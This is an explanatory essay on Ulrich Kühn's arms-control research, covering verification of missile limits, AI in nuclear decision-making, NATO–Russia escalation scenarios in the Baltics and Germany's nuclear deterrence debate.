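But the same history also shows the danger of vague principles, which allowed both sides in Europe to justify almost anything. "Responsible behaviour" is also very vague, and Kühn and Williams acknowledge the problem of who decides what counts as responsible. Most of the recent initiatives came from the United States and its allies, including NATO's principles on military AI and a British-led UN resolution on conduct in space. China could easily see them as a way to restrict its options, much as Russia came to see Europe's security arrangements.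 Kühn and Williams hope that other countries will use their bargaining power to shape the rules.

China may also prefer competition. If American commanders fear that an incident near Taiwan could get out of control, they may stay further away, which suits Beijing. Rules that make such encounters safer could make them more frequent. China has already said that preventing crises should come before managing them. Kühn and Williams explain that China means American warships should keep out of its neighbouring waters, and they admit that Beijing may not be interested. The offer is most likely to succeed where an accident would hurt both countries and neither gains from uncertainty, as with an unannounced missile test.

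### Checking numbers and checking conduct

The two kinds of arms control also need different kinds of verification. For example, a treaty might allow a country 100 missile launchers, five at each of 20 bases, and let its rival inspect five randomly chosen bases each year. If the country secretly adds ten launchers, each at a different base, the inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first year. If it puts all ten at one base, the chance is only 25 per cent, but it rises to 68 per cent over four years, and satellites might notice the crowding. These inspections would miss launchers hidden elsewhere, which is why some treaties also allow visits to undeclared sites.

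If a rule required each country to give a day's notice before launching a long-range missile, its rival could check compliance without visiting a base. The rival's satellites would detect the heat of a launch, and its officers would know within minutes whether they had received notice.

Rules on conduct are easy to verify when the conduct is visible from outside, but the newest technologies are often the least visible. For example, a promise not to put malicious software into the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is far harder to check. The targeted state may never find the software. If it does, it may not know who put it there, or whether the intruder wanted to spy on the system or disable it.

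Informal promises are also easy to break. A country can abandon a promise about conduct in an hour, whereas building 100 launchers takes years and gives its rival time to respond. Legally binding treaties can fail too, as the CFE Treaty did when Russia suspended it. But Russia waited five years after NATO refused to ratify the adapted version, and Kühn takes this as evidence that institutions restrain even powerful states for a while. An informal promise would probably have delayed Russia for less time. Such promises are better suited to preventing misunderstandings in peacetime than to restraining a government that has decided to fight.

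### Tracking missiles from a distance

Kühn still supports limits on weapons themselves. In 2023 he, Moritz Kütt and Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO in Moscow, proposed a way to verify missile locations without regular inspections. For instance, Russia might agree to keep certain missiles east of the Urals, and the United States might agree to keep similar ones out of Europe.

The two sides would first design an electronic tag together, with a casing that shows any tampering. Inspectors would watch technicians attach it to a missile launcher, and the host could choose a place for this well away from its sensitive bases. The tag would determine its position, most simply from navigation satellites such as GPS, and transmit a signal. To protect military secrets, the signal could show only whether the launcher was inside the forbidden area. If it was, the other side would ask for an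 explanation.

This limit on location data is important for crisis stability because a live map of Russia's launchers could be used to target them, and Russia might feel pressure to fire its missiles before it lost them. The signals could also arrive a few hours late, leaving time to clear up a mistake. But a launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 300 kilometres in six hours, so the delay would give a cheat a head start.

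Someone could also deceive the tag with false satellite signals. Receivers with several antennas can detect this. Alternatively, the tag could carry motion sensors that need no outside signal, but their errors grow with time, and a modest system could be wrong by up to 300 kilometres after a day. The host, which has possession of the tag, could also disable it and blame a malfunction.

The biggest gap is that tags can't be used to detect untagged missiles. A country could tag 50 launchers and hide a fifty-first, so the scheme would still need satellites or occasional inspections to find undeclared weapons. Geography is also a problem, because a missile with a range of 5,500 kilometres could reach most of Europe from just east of the Urals. Tags would work best for governments that intend to keep an agreement and need an affordable way to prove it.

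### AI and the Biden–Xi statement

Software has no equivalent of a tag. An inspector who examined the code of an early-warning system would learn its weaknesses, and the operators could change the code as soon as the inspector left. Civilian and military AI also use much of the same hardware. Kühn and Williams doubt that traditional arms control methods can work for AI, so they focus on how it is used. They want the United States and China to keep the practice of handing nuclear decisions to AI without human oversight from becoming accepted behaviour.

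Rules about use can also cover several technologies at once. A rule against attacking early-warning satellites, for example, would apply whether the attacker used malware, a laser or a missile. Kühn's 2022 survey report concluded that governments should not regulate new technologies one at a time.

Kühn and Williams returned to the subject in 2025 in *Governing the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, their introduction to the journal issue they edited. IFSH's publication list gives the subtitle as "Actors, Technologies, and Regulation", which suggests a broader scope than promises between armed forces. Private companies develop much of the relevant AI, so a promise by two presidents may also require rules for suppliers who took no part in the talks.

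Kühn and Williams's approach to AI had its first real test in November 2024, seven months after the 2024 essay, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the kind of agreement Kühn and Williams had recommended, an informal statement about conduct on a subject where the two countries' interests overlapped. It also showed that China would discuss nuclear risk when nobody asked it to limit its arsenal.

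Kühn and Williams say that such initiatives must produce "meaningful constraints", but the statement ruled out letting a computer order a nuclear attack, which neither government was known to be planning. It did not define human control or include a way to verify it. It also set no rules for AI in early warning, where a false report could mislead leaders even if they still make every decision themselves.

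The statement has no legal force, and Biden left office two months later. As of late 2026, the two countries appear to have no public agreement that turns it into detailed rules. Diplomats can still build on it. A useful next step would be for both countries to promise not to treat an AI system's warning as proof of an attack until people have confirmed it from a separate source. Neither could verify from outside that the other was complying, but both would have good reason to keep the promise because a false alarm could destroy them both.

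## How a European crisis could turn nuclear, and the German deterrence debate

Kühn's most detailed account of how NATO and Russia could go to war is *Preventing Escalation in the Baltics* (2018), a study he worked on at Carnegie. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania belong to NATO, border Russia and have Russian minorities. Russia can move troops there by land much faster than NATO can by sea or air. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO sent four multinational battalions to the three countries and Poland. The battalions were too weak to stop an invasion, but they were meant to act as a trip wire, so that an attack on one country would involve soldiers from many.

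Kühn describes three routes to war:

- **Deliberate escalation:** Russia seizes part of eastern Latvia before the allied battalion near Riga can get there, and dares NATO to take it back.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** Each side takes steps it considers defensive, and the other mistakes them for preparations to attack.
- **Accidental escalation:** A Russian jet crashes into an American destroyer in the Baltic Sea and kills 42 sailors. Washington sends an aircraft carrier before its allies have agreed on what happened.

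All three scenarios lead to nuclear threats. In the deliberate one, Russia also explodes a small nuclear weapon over the North Sea as a warning. Kühn notes that most Western experts thought a land grab very unlikely, but he included it because so much would be at stake.

### From a street fight to a nuclear threat

The inadvertent scenario begins in Riga on 9 May, the day Russians celebrate victory over Nazi Germany. Two people die in ethnic clashes. Rumours spread on social media, crowds of ethnic Russians take to the streets, and nationalists in Moscow demand that Putin help them. NATO can't tell whether the Kremlin organised the unrest or is itself losing control of events.

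NATO sends its battalion in Latvia to patrol the Russian border, far from the protests. Russia responds with large military drills. Some allies think Moscow is reacting to the patrols, while others suspect it is preparing to invade. NATO prepares to send its Spearhead Force, which can be ready in less than a week. But this force could not survive a Russian attack on its own, so NATO also has to consider readying the rest of its response force, which Moscow could mistake for an invasion army. Russia gathers about 40,000 troops near the border and warns of severe consequences. NATO says the deployment will continue. A few hours later, Russia announces a nationwide drill of its nuclear forces.

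NATO's best move now depends on Moscow's motive, which NATO doesn't know. Halting the deployment could end the crisis if Moscow fears an attack, but it could invite an invasion if Moscow is testing NATO's resolve.

Suppose sending the troops carries a 30 per cent risk of war if Moscow is afraid and 5 per cent if it is testing NATO. Halting them carries a 5 per cent risk if Moscow is afraid and 40 per cent if it is testing NATO. On these invented figures, halting is safer only if NATO puts the chance that Moscow is afraid above about 58 per cent. An ally who puts it at 50 per cent should favour sending the troops, and one who puts it at 70 per cent should favour halting them. Talking to Moscow could help the allies agree, although a government planning an attack would also claim to be afraid.

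Kühn's scenarios show how a war could start, but he doesn't estimate how likely each is. He also concedes that governments have contained serious incidents before, such as when Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015.

### What Kühn recommended and what has changed

RAND, an American research organisation, had proposed stationing about 35,000 troops in the region, with up to 70,000 more as reinforcements. Kühn thought this would divide NATO and might lead Russia to attack before the force was in place or to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons.

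Kühn preferred to repair NATO's trip wire. He wanted an American battalion, split among the three Baltic states, to patrol the border. He recommended that NATO decide in advance what would trigger reinforcements and what its troops should do during riots, protect its transport hubs, and leave its nuclear posture unchanged. He also wanted NATO to consider funding Russian-language media jointly with the European Union, and to count spending on civilian resilience towards its defence spending target. To reduce the risk of accidents, he proposed that Poland and the Baltic states negotiate agreements with Russia to prevent military incidents. He also advised NATO to prepare proposals for limits on heavy weapons in the region, and suggested it could threaten to send more troops if Russia refused to negotiate.

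Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NATO has moved towards larger deployments despite the earlier advice against them. In 2022 it agreed to expand its battalions to brigades where necessary, and Germany is building up a permanent brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania. Finland and Sweden have joined the alliance, which makes it easier to reinforce the Baltic states but also adds Finland's border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long. The Baltic states are also preparing a defence line of bunkers, trenches and sites for minefields. Max Mutschler supports this approach in *Abschreckung vs. Rüstungskontrolle* (2026), an article in the German peace research journal Wissenschaft & Frieden, because it makes an attack likely to fail without threatening massive retaliation.

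Russia has not responded to the build-up with the preventive attack that Kühn feared, but this is weak evidence that he was wrong, because its army has been committed to the war in Ukraine. His plan for regional arms limits now looks unlikely to succeed, since Russia has left the treaty on conventional forces. His proposal on resilience has fared better. In 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, of which up to 1.5 percentage points can go to areas such as infrastructure and civil preparedness.

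Kühn's advice on early decisions and crisis communication has held up best. More troops make a land grab harder, but they can't stop a jet from hitting a ship. *A US Framework for Baltic Security and Russia Policy*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, also treats the Baltic states as a potential trip wire. It attributes much of the risk to the Baltic governments' hard line, whereas Kühn found that many Baltic officials wanted to avoid provoking Russia unnecessarily.

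### The INF Treaty and the return of missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States. In 1979 NATO decided to station American missiles in Europe while offering talks on limits. Some could hit Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes, leaving Soviet leaders little time to check a warning. The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of this kind, whether nuclear or conventional, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Similar weapons on ships and aircraft remained legal.

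From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. Washington withdrew in August 2019.

Kühn called his 2019 article on Europe after the treaty *Between a rock and a hard place*. The options he had set out in the Baltic report a year earlier help to explain the title. Accepting new American ground-launched missiles could put Russia at a disadvantage, but it would end the treaty and might divide NATO. Europe could instead rely on conventional cruise missiles aboard American ships and bombers, with better missile defences around transport hubs. It could also increase diplomatic pressure, together with Asian countries within range of the Russian missiles. Kühn wanted to exhaust diplomacy first and then use only military measures that the treaty allowed. The end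 of the treaty removed the legal objection to ground-launched missiles, but deploying them could still divide NATO.

In July 2024 Washington and Berlin announced that American long-range conventional missiles would come to Germany from 2026. An analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the decision as part of a long-term strategy that would allow NATO to strike far from where it was attacked. In IPS Journal's *Anything but routine*, a critic of the plan points out that it involved only Germany, whereas Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor at the time of NATO's 1979 missile decision, had insisted that his country must not be the only host. The critic also notes that the 2024 plan came without the kind of arms control offer that NATO had made in 1979.

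Pressenza, a campaigning news outlet, reported in February 2026 that the missiles were due at the end of the year. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that they have arrived. In November 2024, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable missile in the formerly banned range, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025, it said it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying missiles in that range.

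Germany is also buying long-range conventional weapons for what it calls "deep precision strike". In *The Unintended Consequences of German Deterrence* (2026), Kühn argues that the theory behind these plans is unclear and that policy-makers have not fully acknowledged the possible side effects.

French officials are also increasingly concerned that the German weapons could escalate a conflict with Russia, according to a November 2026 *Financial Times* report cited in *Europäische Deep-Strike-Fähigkeiten und die Frage der nuklearen Eskalation* (2026), an article on the German defence news site hartpunkt. If a German missile hit a Russian base that housed nuclear weapons, Russia might threaten a nuclear response, and France would have to decide how to react to a crisis it had not started.

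There is also a serious argument for the weapons. Without them, Germany could respond to a Russian missile attack on its cities only by intercepting what missiles it could and asking its allies to strike back. With them, it could make a conventional threat of its own, which is less drastic than a nuclear one. But Mutschler warns that in a crisis leaders would have to decide quickly whether to use such weapons, without knowing the other side's red lines. He wants Germany to develop proposals for limiting them, ideally through a ban covering a large area. Kühn also thinks a new approach to arms control should accompany German rearmament, but he considers the prospects "dim".

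### The nuclear crisis of autumn 2022

The war in Ukraine has already brought one serious nuclear scare. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv and were threatening a large Russian force around Kherson. American intelligence put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use at "fifty percent or higher", according to the Belfer Center's summary of Kühn's *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (2026).

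In *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025), Kühn asks why Russia held back and compares three families of theories. In rationalist theories, leaders weigh costs and benefits, and the threat of retaliation may deter them. Normative theories emphasise moral and social restraints, such as an international taboo against nuclear weapons. Institutionalist theories focus on the influence of rules and organisations.

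Kühn concludes that all the major theories can explain Russia's restraint to some degree, because there is no verifiable evidence to decide between them. He thinks deterrence and the nuclear taboo stand out, and proposes a model that combines several causes. This cautious answer is probably right. To go further, historians would need to know what Putin and his advisers discussed, and even then deterrence and the taboo could be hard to separate. For example, if Putin worried about how China would react, he may have respected the taboo or simply feared losing Chinese trade.

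Russia may also have been bluffing. According to an analysis in The Moscow Times (2022), Western intelligence agencies said in October 2022 that they had seen no signs of nuclear deployment, though they would probably not have detected a decision by Putin to use nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) introduces a study of more than 400 nuclear-related statements and actions. The study found that Russian and Western signals differed markedly, and that most of the Russian ones pointed to the risk of nuclear escalation. Russia clearly used nuclear fear as a political tool, but that doesn't prove it was always bluffing.

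George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, thinks the risk of Russian nuclear use was serious at least once. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), he dismisses most of Russia's so-called threats, but says evidence from late September and early October 2022 indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for possible nuclear use. William Burns, then director of the CIA, also spoke in 2024 of "a genuine risk". Both judgements rely partly on secret intelligence, which outsiders can't check.

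Another possibility is that Russia never faced the situation in which it might have used nuclear weapons. The journalist Bob Woodward linked the fifty per cent estimate to the prospect of a trapped Russian army at Kherson, according to *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, a Substack post from June 2026. If the estimate applied only in that case, and the army had a one in five chance of being trapped, the overall risk was one in ten. Russia withdrew its troops across the Dnipro in November, before Ukraine could trap them. On this account, the retreat may explain more than either deterrence or the taboo.

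Kühn and Philipp Fischer published a timeline of the crisis in March 2026. The order of events can rule out some explanations, since an American warning could not have caused an earlier Russian change of course. But even if the warning came first, it may have made no difference.

### A German bomb and American bombs in Germany

Donald Trump's election in 2016 led a few German commentators to ask whether Germany needed its own nuclear weapons. Kühn and Tristan Volpe, an American political scientist, opposed the idea in two articles in 2017. *Keine Atombombe, Bitte* ("No atomic bomb, please") appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, and the other article described the debate as a few elites "testing a taboo".

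Kühn returned to the question with Barbara Kunz, a security researcher now at SIPRI, in a chapter of *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2024), which he edited. They think Germany could probably make a small number of nuclear weapons fairly quickly. The country has 0.35 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for a research reactor, enough for at least 14 bombs, and could convert it into a usable form within weeks. They are less sure that German engineers could build a compact modern warhead.

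The greater obstacles are political. Germany would have to break several agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty that allowed it to reunify in 1990. International inspectors or Germany's British and Dutch partners in uranium enrichment would probably notice the programme. Russia might bomb the facilities before the weapons were ready, and Germany's neighbours might impose sanctions or resort to sabotage. Even if the programme succeeded, Germany would need weapons that could survive a Russian attack, which would probably mean submarines. In a 2022 poll, 71 per cent of Germans rejected access to nuclear weapons of their own.

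Germany already takes part in NATO's nuclear plans. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear bombs in Germany and several other European countries. If the American president authorised their use, German pilots would drop the bombs stored in Germany.

In 2020 Kühn, Fuhrhop and Meier presented an American withdrawal as an opportunity to improve European security. Richter (2020), a retired German colonel and arms control expert, warned that Germany would damage European solidarity if it left nuclear sharing on its own. His objection applies less to their plan, which included a moratorium for both NATO and Russia, than to a simple German exit. But the plan needed Russian restraint, which became much harder to imagine after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 Germany decided to buy F-35s to carry the American nuclear bombs, and for the first time in decades a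 majority of Germans wanted the bombs to stay.

Kühn's position on a German bomb has hardly changed since 2017, but his approach to German defence policy has changed more. In 2018 he wanted NATO to start preparing for arms control with Russia, and in 2020 he was looking for a way to remove American bombs. By 2026 he took continued nuclear sharing and rearmament as given and asked how to limit the damage they might do. He also became more critical of his own field, complaining in the 2024 book that German research on arms control has too often promoted cooperation "for the sake of cooperation".

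### The case for a European deterrent

Those who want a European deterrent start from the danger of relying on Washington. *US Defence Policy* (2026), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, warns Europeans against the "false hope" that NATO in its current form will survive Trump's second term. If America left, Russia could threaten countries without nuclear protection. The war in Ukraine shows that such fears affect policy. Washington refused to enforce a no-fly zone there partly to avoid a direct clash with Russian forces.

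Supporters don't necessarily want a German bomb. Wolfgang Schäuble, a former German finance minister, proposed in 2022 that Germany help pay for France's nuclear weapons in return for shared protection within NATO. Europe would not need as many warheads as Russia, because losing even a few cities would be terrible for Russia, whatever it conquered. Building on an existing arsenal would also be faster and less provocative than starting a German one.

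Kunz and Kühn reply that German politicians have ignored what France is willing to offer. Only the French president can order the use of French nuclear weapons, and France takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning group. Its arsenal of fewer than 300 warheads is too small to destroy Russia's nuclear forces, so it would have to threaten targets such as centres of power. France also reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, as a "last warning". German voters might find both the targeting and the first-use policy hard to accept. Other Europeans might resent depending on Paris for their survival, and a future nationalist president could withdraw the protection. Kunz and Kühn also fear that Russia would take countermeasures that left Europe less safe.

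Some of these objections have weakened since 2024. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since announced talks with President Emmanuel Macron on European nuclear deterrence within NATO (Payne 2026). France also has a new nuclear doctrine, and in March 2026 Kühn contributed to a published debate on whether it is ambitious enough, according to IFSH's publication list, *Neueste Veröffentlichungen*. The claim that Paris was not interested in closer cooperation is therefore much weaker. But the talks don't settle who would decide on nuclear use, or whether a French president would risk Paris to defend Vilnius.

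In his conclusion to the 2024 book, Kühn predicted that calls for a nuclear alternative would return if Trump won again, and he warned that Germany's dependence on the United States could become "explosive" as Washington turned its attention to China. His answer to the advocates is therefore incomplete. He and Kunz give good reasons to think that a German bomb would be dangerous and a French guarantee difficult, but those reasons don't show that the American guarantee can be trusted. He returned to the subject in the 2025 *Arms Control Today* article *Is Europe Moving to an Independent Nuclear Deterrent?*

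Stronger conventional forces could reduce Germany's dependence without a new nuclear arsenal. In its new military strategy, the government names Russia as the most immediate threat and makes deterrence and collective defence a priority, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reading Germany's Rearmament* (2026). Critics writing in War on the Rocks consider the strategy too hesitant and its timeline inconsistent. Kühn worries that more weapons will not automatically make Germany safer. Air defences, ammunition and troops in Lithuania would help stop an invasion while posing little threat to Russia's nuclear forces. Missiles that can reach deep into Russia could also help, but Germany would need to decide which targets to spare and convince Moscow that it would spare them.
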